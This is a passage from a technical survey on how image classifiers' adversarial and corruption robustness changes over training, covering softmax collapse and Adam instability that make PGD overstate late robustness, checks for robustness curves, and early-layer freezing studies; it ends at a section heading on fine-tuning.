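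Sharpness-aware minimisation limits a different kind of steepness, the rise in loss when the weights change. The two are connected through the first layer. If that layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, then changing the input by δ has the same effect as changing the matrix:

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x$$

A network whose loss barely rises under such changes to W should also resist the matching changes to the input. Relative to the size of W, the change is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖. For a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at half brightness, that is 0.8% at a budget of 1/255 and 6% at 8/255, so a loss that is flat only over a small range of weights could protect against the smaller attack but not the larger one. The protection is also incomplete because sharpness-aware minimisation guards against one change of weights shared by a whole batch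 of images, while an attacker chooses a separate δ for each image.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) show that raw sharpness can be misleading. They rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without changing its robustness. Its largest curvature, a common measure of sharpness, fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down. As with doubling the scores, the measure can change a lot while the model's answers stay the same.

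Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, adjusting for the scale of the weights. They found that flatter networks were generally more robust across many kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and that weight decay reduced robust overfitting. They warn that flatness of the loss on clean images can't be expected to track robustness. Sharpness-aware minimisation in accuracy-only training flattens only the clean loss, and Gubri and colleagues measured its effect on transfer, not on robustness.

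## Whether robustness returns after very long training

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported that when networks were trained long after clean accuracy had levelled off, their accuracy under PGD eventually began to rise. The paper called this delayed robustness and treated it as a form of grokking, in which a network starts to classify new data correctly long after it has fitted its training data. Most of the explanations so far predict instead that a network becomes more fragile late in accuracy-only training. If the paper is right, the loss of robustness is temporary and more training could reverse it.

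### Delayed robustness under PGD

The simplest case was a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Its accuracy under attack started to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the data. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, also began to improve at around 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack almost equalled its clean accuracy. An ordinary 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps, so the rise began well within a normal training length.

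Humayun and colleagues found the same pattern in small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They also found it in a 12-layer transformer that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. The attack on the transformer altered the vectors that represent the text inside the model, not the characters themselves.

Their attack budgets were 0.03 to 0.20 of the input range, or about 8/255 to 51/255. Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 had zero accuracy even at 8/255. A result so different from others suggests either a major discovery or a failed attack.

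The effect came earlier with larger batches, bigger networks and more training data, and later when the digits had random labels. With batch normalisation, it disappeared or came much later.

### Local complexity

A network with ReLU activations is linear in pieces. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A boundary between regions lies wherever the input to some neuron crosses zero, because the neuron switches on or off there. Local complexity estimates how many of these boundaries pass close to a given input x:

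1. Choose P random directions $v_p$ at right angles to one another, usually 25.
2. Move a small distance r, usually 0.005, both ways along each direction, which gives the 2P points $x \pm r v_p$.
3. Pass these points through the network and count, in each layer, the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others.
4. Add up the counts over all layers, and average the totals over many inputs.

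Local complexity in most of the networks fell at first, rose while the network fitted its data, and then fell again. Accuracy under attack improved during the second fall. Humayun and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice through three training digits and found that the region boundaries had moved away from the digits and gathered near the decision boundary. They called this region migration, and argued that the large linear regions it leaves around the data make the network robust.

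Large linear regions don't make a classifier robust by themselves. A linear classifier has a local complexity of zero everywhere, and it can still be very fragile. Robustness depends on the margin divided by the gradient, and a large linear region only makes that formula more accurate. Local complexity also covers only a tiny neighbourhood. An L-infinity budget of 0.06 on a digit with 784 pixels allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.68, over 300 times the neighbourhood's usual radius r.

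### How large score gaps mislead PGD

Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the late rise in robustness under PGD. Accuracy was much lower when they attacked the same networks with AutoAttack+, a version of AutoAttack that uses more compute. They trace the apparent robustness to rounding errors in the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) and oversized steps by the Adam optimiser, both side effects of very long training.

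The rounding errors arise because accuracy-only training keeps scaling up the scores after the network has fitted its data. To compute the softmax, software subtracts the largest score from all the others and adds up their exponentials. For a confident, correct prediction, this sum is 1 plus a tiny remainder $e^{-m}$, where

$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{j\ne y} e^{z_j}$$

is the gap between the correct score and the others combined. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format, the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, according to Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The threshold is about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this softmax collapse.

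PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which combines the gradients of all the scores:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\ne y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

When $p_y$ rounds to 1, the term for the correct class becomes 0, while the terms for the other classes remain. Barron and colleagues give the example of scores 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The factor $p_y - 1$ should be about −0.00000003, but the computer returns 0. The factors for the two wrong classes are still about 0.000000015 each.

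PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values alone don't weaken the attack, but a missing term can reverse the sign. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one step raises the correct class's score by 3 and a rival's by 1. An attacker should darken the pixel, which narrows the gap between the scores by 2 per step. If the correct class's term has vanished from the gradient, only the rival's term remains, so PGD brightens the pixel and widens the gap.

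Once the gap exceeds about 88, the exponentials of the wrong classes round to zero as well. Every term is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's answers, so it can be used to expose the error. Croce and Hein tried this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose input gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Plain PGD was ineffective on the original scores but far more successful on the divided ones. Van den Beemt and colleagues use the same idea in an attack called ScaledPGD, which shrinks the scores whenever the highest and lowest differ by more than 20. This limit is slightly too high for 32-bit arithmetic, because if all nine wrong classes score 20 below the correct one, m is 17.8 and the correct class's term still vanishes.

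### How Adam's steps grow when gradients shrink

Adam's oversized steps can occur even in networks trained with squared error, which involves no softmax. At each step t, Adam updates two running averages from the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to a weight θ:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{v_t}+\delta}\;m_t$$

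Here $m_t$ is the average gradient (not the score gap m), γ is the learning rate, and δ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ keeps the steps at a similar size whether gradients are large or small. After thousands of steps with tiny gradients, $v_t$ is tiny too. If a larger gradient then appears, $m_t$ changes faster than $v_t$, and the weight changes by a very large amount relative to the gradient.

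*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a learning rate of 0.001, $β_1$ = 0.9 and $β_2$ = 0.95. After the average gradient has fallen to $3\times10^{-9}$, a gradient of $1.2\times10^{-7}$ appears. This raises $m_t$ to about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ to $2.7\times10^{-8}$, so the weight moves by about 0.0004. In the paper's experiments, typical steps in the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the network's predictions became almost random. If δ were raised to $10^{-4}$, the same gradient would move the weight by only about 0.00000015.

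In networks trained with cross-entropy, softmax collapse can trigger these jumps. While nearly all training examples are past the rounding threshold, their gradients are close to zero and $v_t$ decays. When a few examples drop back below the threshold, their missing gradient terms return and Adam takes too large a step. Liu and colleagues eliminated the resulting loss spikes by computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

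Van den Beemt and colleagues used two remedies for the oversized steps. One was to raise δ to $10^{-4}$, and the other was to use AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far, so a long run of small gradients can't enlarge later steps.

How oversized steps weaken PGD is less clear than how rounding does. They seem to damage the network, since the unstable runs accumulated dead neurons, which output zero for every training image. A dead neuron passes no gradient back to the input, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward changes that would switch it on again. This may partly explain why the attack weakens.

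### What happened when the causes were removed

Van den Beemt and colleagues trained the MNIST network on 1,000 digits for 10 million steps with squared error and for 1 million with cross-entropy. They also trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on all of CIFAR-10 for 1 million steps. All attacks had a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. The stronger attack in the table is AutoAttack+ for squared error and ScaledPGD for cross-entropy.

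| Data and loss | Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squared error | Adam, δ = 10⁻⁸ | rises late | much lower, but above zero |
| MNIST, squared error | AMSGrad, or δ = 10⁻⁴ | no late rise | not reported |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 32-bit | rises late | much lower, but above zero |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 64-bit | no late rise | no late rise |
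| CIFAR-10, squared error | Adam, δ = 10⁻⁸ | small, noisy rise | almost zero |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | AMSGrad | smaller and steadier | almost zero |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 32-bit | large, sudden rise | almost zero |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 64-bit | same rise, but later | almost zero |

The MNIST results are convincing because each remedy targets one cause and prevents the late rise. Repeats with other random seeds gave the same pattern. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its steps, further separates the two causes. It produced no late rise in 20 million steps with squared error, but with cross-entropy, accuracy under PGD trended upward as softmax collapse became common.

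On CIFAR-10, 64-bit arithmetic only postponed the rise. Van den Beemt and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections in a ResNet, which add each block's input to its output. Without normalisation, the scores grew so fast that they exceeded even the 64-bit limits within a million steps. Batch normalisation normally limits these values, which would explain why it removed the effect in the original experiments.

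The results also undermine region migration as a cause of robustness. With default Adam, local complexity around the training digits began its second fall at about the time the loss became unstable. With AMSGrad, it rose smoothly and then levelled off instead of falling again. Region migration may therefore be another effect of unstable training.

Some MNIST networks with unstable losses stayed more robust than before, even under AutoAttack+ or ScaledPGD. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that these attacks may still miss some adversarial examples, and also that the jumps in loss may leave a network with fewer working neurons that really is more robust. Formal verification could help decide between these explanations because it can prove that no input change within a set size limit alters the network's answer.

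Humayun and colleagues reported one test with AutoAttack, in which robustness also rose. But clean test accuracy was rising late in training too (delayed generalisation), so accuracy under attack could have risen simply because the network was learning to classify.

The CIFAR-10 results are less conclusive than they seem, because a perturbation budget of 15/255 is far too large to detect changes in an ordinary network's robustness. Accuracy near zero under a strong attack rules out the dramatic recovery that appeared under PGD, but robustness at 1/255 could still have risen, fallen or stayed the same over those million steps.

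### Late gains under stronger attacks

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, build directly on delayed robustness. Massive activations are a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The paper argues that they cause region migration. If h is the input to a layer, its distance from the boundary where a neuron with weights w and bias b switches is

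$$\frac{|w^{\top}h+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A single very large entry in h can make this distance large for every neuron that gives that entry enough weight. Small changes to the input then don't switch any neurons on or off, and local complexity falls. This result concerns the boundaries between linear regions and doesn't show that the decision boundary is further away.

The criticism of PGD mostly does not apply to the attacks in this study. Fahradyan and colleagues used the four parts of AutoAttack, including its scale-free loss, so softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the late gains in robustness. However, they ran each gradient-based attack for 10 steps instead of the standard 100. They also ran the gradient-free attack with 2,000 queries instead of 5,000, and left it out for text models. Their robustness figures may therefore still be too high.

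They tested the ResNet-18 and the vision transformers at a perturbation budget of 0.0025, or about 0.6/255, which is about 24 times smaller than the 15/255 van den Beemt and colleagues used. Both sets of results could be correct, because an ordinary network could become somewhat more robust to tiny changes to its input late in training and still fail completely at 15/255.

Even if such a gain held up against a perfect attack, it could come from Adam's jumps rather than from long training itself. Fahradyan and colleagues trained every smaller network with Adam and don't report a comparison with AMSGrad or 64-bit arithmetic. Their MNIST network combined Adam with squared error, as did one of the networks in which van den Beemt and colleagues found robustness that survived strong attacks.

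Fahradyan and colleagues also tried to show that the largest activations cause robustness by setting them to zero. In a small text transformer, this reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57%. But zeroing the largest activations also cut clean accuracy from 63% to 26%. A network damaged that badly would probably have small margins even if those activations played no special role in robustness.

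An older claim that longer training improves robustness was based on a different attack. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image networks well past the point of almost perfect training accuracy. During this phase, the last-layer representations of each class contract toward a single point and the classes spread evenly apart, a pattern they call neural collapse. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. DeepFool uses the gradients of the class scores rather than the loss, so softmax collapse can't distort its results.

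Their measure of robustness improved by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 between the start of this phase and the last epoch. A mean ten times the median suggests that a few networks gained a lot and most gained little. They tested only 100 images per network. They also cut the learning rate twice during each run, which could have affected robustness too. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) concludes that the connection between neural collapse and robustness is still unclear. One successful form of adversarial training produced no neural collapse.

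### Checks for a robustness curve

Scores grow during training, so rounding errors affect late checkpoints more than early ones and make PGD less reliable when a decline in robustness should appear. Suppose true robust accuracy falls from 40% to 25%, and PGD misses adversarial examples for 2% of images at the early checkpoint and 15% at the late one. Measured robust accuracy would then fall from 42% to 40%, a drop of 2 points instead of 15. PGD may therefore underestimate a decline, or show a late recovery that did not happen.

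The size of the error depends on the training run. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax collapse happens only when the model gives the correct class a probability within about 0.00000006 of 1. Barron and colleagues describe such extreme probabilities as uncommon in standard large-scale training. But if an evaluator runs the attack in bfloat16 to save memory, collapse begins at a probability of about 99.6%, which ordinary classifiers often exceed.

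The problem can also occur when the training loss is smooth. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 in small batches for a million steps. About half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero, yet the loss curve had no spikes.

A sound curve of robustness over training needs these checks:

- Attack every checkpoint with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and with at least one method that uses no gradients. AutoAttack at its standard settings does both.
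- At each checkpoint, report the typical score gap, the share of examples with a loss of exactly zero, and the share of zeros in the input gradient. If any of these rises as accuracy under PGD recovers, the recovery is suspect.
- Repeat the attack after dividing the scores by several constants, or with both the loss and the gradients in 64-bit arithmetic. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derives a scaling factor that minimises rounding error, and reports stronger attacks than with AutoAttack's scale-free loss.
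- Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and do this separately for the last checkpoint. Settings that are sufficient for an early model may be too weak for a late one.
- Test adversarial examples made on early checkpoints against the late model. If they fool it on images where its own gradients led nowhere, the attack on the late model has failed.
- Include budgets near or below 1/255, and one budget so large that any model must fail. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy above chance means the attack isn't working.
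- For very long runs, plot the training loss at every step and repeat the training with AMSGrad or a larger δ. A change in robustness that disappears with a stable optimiser is probably due to Adam's jumps, not to long training as such.

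## Early layers and resistance to blur, noise and weather

Most of the altered images a classifier receives in use are blurred, noisy or foggy by accident. The few studies that have followed whole networks through training found that accuracy on corrupted images mostly rose, even though there is good evidence that features in the first layers become less stable.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

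The usual test of resistance to blur, noise and weather is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It consists of the ImageNet validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption applied, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital ones, such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Networks tested on these images should not have trained on them.

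Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older image network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the ratio of a model's error rate to AlexNet's over the 15 corruptions and is written as a percentage. Lower is better. ResNet-50 makes 66% as many errors as AlexNet in fog and 89% as many under glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7.

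Like robust accuracy, mCE improves when a network simply gets better at classifying. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, but its advantage shrinks when the images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet and perhaps slightly less so.

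### Random noise in the linear model

The linear regression with one strong and 100 weak features shows how noise and attacks can differ. Suppose that, instead of an attack, every feature receives independent random noise with standard deviation τ. The expected error is then

$$s^2 + \tau^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $s^2$ is the clean error. The table follows the same training run as before. Noise of 0.05 typically moves each feature about as far as the attacker with a budget of 0.05 can.

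| Time t | Clean error | Error with noise 0.05 | Error with noise 0.2 | Error under attack, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 0.023 | 0.37 | 2.21 |

Under mild noise, the error falls for most of the run and rises only slightly at the end, far less than the sixteenfold rise under attack.

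Learning n weak features of variance v and true weight w\* adds $n\tau^2w^{*2}$ to the error from noise. The ratio of this added error to the drop in clean error is τ²/v, compared with ε²n/v under attack. The ratio for noise doesn't depend on n because random changes to different features partly offset one another. With 100 weak features, an attack therefore adds about 100 times as much error as noise of the same size.

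Heavy noise can still make error fall and then rise during training. At τ = 0.2, the noise variance is four times the variance of each weak feature, so learning those features adds more error than it removes. The linear model therefore predicts that a corruption becomes more harmful during training only if it is strong compared with the patterns the network learns late.

### Less stable features in the early layers

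*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, by Jiangang Yang and colleagues, argues that ordinary training weakens corruption robustness, starting with the layers nearest the image. Yang and colleagues focused on these layers after training a simple linear classifier on the features from one layer at a time. They found that well-known training methods such as AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in the deeper layers of ResNet-50 but left it almost unchanged in the early ones.

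They then followed ResNet-18 through training and compared each layer's features for clean images with its features for corrupted copies of the same images. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has this form in its simplest, linear version:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

X has a row for each clean image and a column for each feature, with each column shifted to average zero. Y is the same table for the corrupted copies, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the layer arranges the corrupted images relative to one another exactly as it arranges the clean ones, and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. With a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the clean and corrupted values.

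In the first layers, CKA fell during training, and it fell more for severe corruptions. In deeper layers, it fluctuated without a trend.

Yang and colleagues found the same contrast with an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the features of a corrupted image reveal about those of its clean original. The estimate, called InfoNCE, comes from a matching game. A scoring function receives the features of one clean image and those of K corrupted images, and has to find the matching copy. If L is its average cross-entropy loss, the mutual information is at least

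$$\log K - L$$

With 256 candidates, perfect matching would give an estimate of about 5.5, and guessing would give 0. The estimate fell during training in the early layers but stayed flat in the last group of layers.

Neither measurement shows that the network classifies corrupted images less accurately, and a hypothetical example with two neighbouring pixels shows why. Their average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 50 steps, and the difference in brightness between them varies with a standard deviation of 10. Each pixel then receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 10.

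| Feature | Variance from the image | Variance from noise | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two pixels | 2,500 | 50 | 0.98 |
| One pixel alone | 2,525 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Difference between them | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |

A layer that learns to detect fine edges will move toward features like the difference, and its CKA under noise will fall. The edges may still help on clean images, and later layers can still use coarse brightness when noise hides the edges. CKA can also miss real damage. A corruption that halves every feature leaves CKA at 1, even though a later neuron with a fixed threshold might stop responding.

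The lack of a trend in the deeper layers also matters, because the early layers affect the network's answer only through the deeper ones. If corruption increasingly disrupted the whole network, we'd expect some sign of it there.

Yang and colleagues also froze the early layers from early, middle and late checkpoints and retrained the rest of the network around each version. With early layers from an early checkpoint, the loss rose gently as they perturbed the input. With layers from a late checkpoint, it rose more steeply, and retraining the deeper layers didn't remove the difference.

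This experiment is better evidence than the feature comparisons because it changes the early layers and measures the effect on the finished network. But it measures that effect by the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is. In a two-class task, a perturbation that turns a margin of +4 into −4 raises the cross-entropy loss by 4. If all the network's scores were doubled, its answers would be the same, but the loss would rise by 8. A network built on fully trained early layers may be more confident, and then its loss surface would be steeper even if it made no more mistakes.

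The main paper shows that early features become less stable and that the choice of early layers affects the loss surface. It has no curve of the whole network's accuracy on corrupted images across epochs, so it does not show that corruption robustness peaks early and then declines.

### Freezing and resetting the early layers

Yang and colleagues based two training methods on this finding. Both split the weights into early-layer weights $\theta_s$ and deeper-layer weights $\theta_d$, and train only on the usual classification loss.

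In early-phase stabilisation, all layers train together until epoch τ. The early layers then stay fixed while the deeper ones continue:

$$\theta_s^{(t+1)} = \theta_s^{(t)} \quad\text{for } t \ge \tau$$

In asymmetric weight reversion, the developer saves a copy of the early layers at some epoch and continues training the whole network. At a later epoch, the developer replaces the current early layers with the saved copy and trains the restored layers at a much lower learning rate from then on. The deeper layers keep their current weights at the swap, then adapt to the older features as training continues.

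A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs averaged 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C with ordinary training, 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. Sharpness-aware minimisation reached only 39.8%.

They also trained five other networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and mCE averaged over four corrupted test sets.

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, frozen | Clean, reset | mCE, ordinary | mCE, frozen | mCE, reset |
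|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 60.2 | 56.9 | 58.4 |

The mCE fell in every case, by between 0.6 and 11.5 points. Wide ResNet-50 had the two largest improvements, and no other network improved by more than 4.7 points. Clean accuracy changed by a point or less, and EfficientFormer-L1 became more accurate with both methods.

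The loss of accuracy was larger on the full ImageNet dataset. When Yang and colleagues combined freezing or resetting with five common training techniques, such as AugMix and dropout, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points in nine of the ten combinations. Average mCE improved by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, and on one of the four corrupted test sets it got worse in six of the ten combinations.

Other tasks show a similar trade-off. YOLOv5, an object detector, lost 1.9 points of average precision on clean images and gained 4.4 on corrupted ones. DeepLabV3+, which labels every pixel of an image, lost 1.1 points on clean images from the ADE20K collection and gained 0.7 on corrupted ones. On real photographs of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, DeepLabV3+'s average score rose by 0.1 points and a second network's rose by 0.7. Both networks did slightly worse in rain. The benefit therefore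 seems much larger for computer-generated corruptions than for real bad weather.

### Whether the early layers need to learn anything

If training first makes the early layers robust and then makes them less robust, freezing them should work best after the first few epochs. Freezing them at epoch 0 should work less well, because they would still have their random starting weights.

Yang and colleagues varied the epoch at which they froze the early layers of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, from 0 to 40. They report that robustness tended to fall slightly as they froze the layers later, but that freezing beat ordinary training at every setting. In their published algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 means that the early layers never train. For resetting, the choice of epoch for the saved copy, anywhere between 0 and 30, also had little effect on the result.

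Robust features learned early are therefore probably not needed for the gain. More simply, freezing may help by limiting what the early layers can fit. The two-pixel example suggests how random weights could be enough. A random filter mixes the average of the two pixels with their difference. The average varies much more between images, so the output mostly follows coarse brightness. Noise disturbs this output less than the output of a filter trained to pick out fine edges. Consistent with this, both methods reduced errors mainly for fine-grained disturbances, those of medium and high spatial frequency.

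The ablation supports part of what Yang and colleagues claim. Training the early layers for longer slightly reduced the finished network's corruption robustness, as expected if training on clean images wears that robustness away. But the ablation undermines the idea that the robustness must first be learned, because the starting weights may already provide it.

Other work shows that networks can classify accurately with random early layers. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) froze the first layer of VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the deeper ones had almost the same accuracy and loss as fully trained networks. But the result depends on which layers stay untrained. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that freezing a set of layers at their starting values throughout training gave a higher test error than training a network normally and then resetting one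 layer at a time.

*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) extended the idea to networks whose spatial filters all stayed random, while training adjusted only how the network combined them. With enough combinations, these networks were somewhat more robust to attacks than networks with learned filters. With fewer, they were about as accurate as the learned-filter networks on clean images but slightly less robust to attacks. The paper describes the gains as mostly academic and unlikely to survive large attack budgets. Because the results concern attacks, they only indirectly support an explanation of corruption robustness.

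Whether restricting the early layers helps depends on the kind of restriction. In the ImageNet-C comparison by Yang and colleagues, a network with Gabor layers, which confine the filters to a family of striped patterns, scored 37.5%, 1.7 points below ordinary training. VOneNet, which puts a model of the brain's primary visual cortex in front of the network, scored 40.3%. Comparing how random, early and late filters affect whole-network accuracy on each corruption would be more informative than the average trend.

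### Accuracy on corrupted images over epochs

The most thorough per-epoch measurements come from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tested them after every one. Among the tests were photographs with artificial fog. They plotted fog accuracy against clean accuracy after passing both through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The checkpoints stayed close to a straight line:

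$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{fog accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

The fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would mean that clean accuracy predicts fog accuracy perfectly. Hundreds of other models followed the same line, including models with different architectures and smaller training sets.

The slope b is positive, so fog accuracy rises with clean accuracy. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.8, for example, a checkpoint with 80% clean accuracy would have about 52% accuracy in fog, and one with 95% clean accuracy would have about 80%. Fog accuracy would therefore go from 65% to 84% of clean accuracy. If fog accuracy had peaked early and then fallen, the later checkpoints would be below the line.

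Noise may behave differently from fog. Across fully trained CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under Gaussian noise poorly (R² = 0.44), and Miller and colleagues don't report a per-epoch curve for noise. Accuracy could therefore decline during training under noise but not under fog, which would fit the opposite effects that batch normalisation has on the two.

Miller and colleagues' explanation for the poor fit resembles the two-pixel example. Ordinary noise adds the same variance to every pattern in an image, including fine ones that vary little between photographs. When they used noise that varied as the photographs do, mostly in coarse patterns, R² rose to 0.93. In their simplified theory, a ridge penalty on the weights also makes a model more robust to ordinary noise, just as it reduces the $\sum_i w_i^2$ term in the linear regression. Accuracy under the same corruptions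 followed clean accuracy more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10, and they leave the reason open.

*ConwayNet* (2026) tracks how noise affects accuracy over the course of training, though only in small, two-layer fully connected networks. It compares an ordinary network with one that has lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Across checkpoints from epoch 10 to epoch 500, the accuracy lost to noise moved in opposite directions in the two networks.

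| Network and data | Points lost at epoch 10 | Points lost at epoch 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MNIST digits | about 13 | about 4.5 |
| Ordinary, EMNIST letters and digits | about 14 | about 8 |
| Ordinary, FashionMNIST clothing | about 10 | about 10 |
| Lateral inhibition, KMNIST Japanese characters | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Lateral inhibition, FashionMNIST clothing | 3.2 | 9.4 |

In the ordinary network, clean accuracy rose while the accuracy lost to noise shrank or held steady, so accuracy on noisy images rose too. In the network with lateral inhibition, clean accuracy rose while accuracy on noisy images stayed almost constant, so the wider gap and apparent drop in robustness came mostly from the improvement on clean images. All of these results come from a single random seed. The images were also simple, low-resolution drawings, which have less of the fine texture that early layers might learn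 to rely on in photographs.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares short and long training runs for two larger networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called DeiT-S. Both did better on clean and corrupted images after 300 epochs of training on ImageNet than after 100.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 76.3 | 55.6 |
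| ResNet-50 | 300 | 78.1 | 50.3 |
| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.9 | 42.8 |

Bai and colleagues label the last column mCE, but the values look like plain error rates. Their standard ResNet-50 scores 57.9, far below the mCE of 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for a similar network, but close to the 60.8% error implied by the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' baseline. If the values are error rates, accuracy on corrupted images as a share of accuracy on clean images rises from 58% to 64% for ResNet-50 and from 68% to 72% for DeiT-S, so better classification of clean images doesn't explain the whole gain.

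For the longer run, Bai and colleagues also restored three techniques that they had left out of the shorter one, including random erasing, which blanks out parts of the training images. These techniques, rather than the longer training, may account for some or all of the extra robustness. Each figure also comes from the end of a complete run, so corruption accuracy could have peaked before the last epoch in any of the runs.

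## Fine-tuning of pre-trained image models

Developers now usually fine-tune an image classifier rather than train one from random weights. They take a network already trained on millions of images and continue training it on their own smaller dataset, normally still for accuracy alone. A run can reach high accuracy within a thousand steps, so researchers can attack many closely spaced checkpoints. These attacks have produced the most direct measurements of robustness rising and then falling.

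### Robust accuracy every 50 steps

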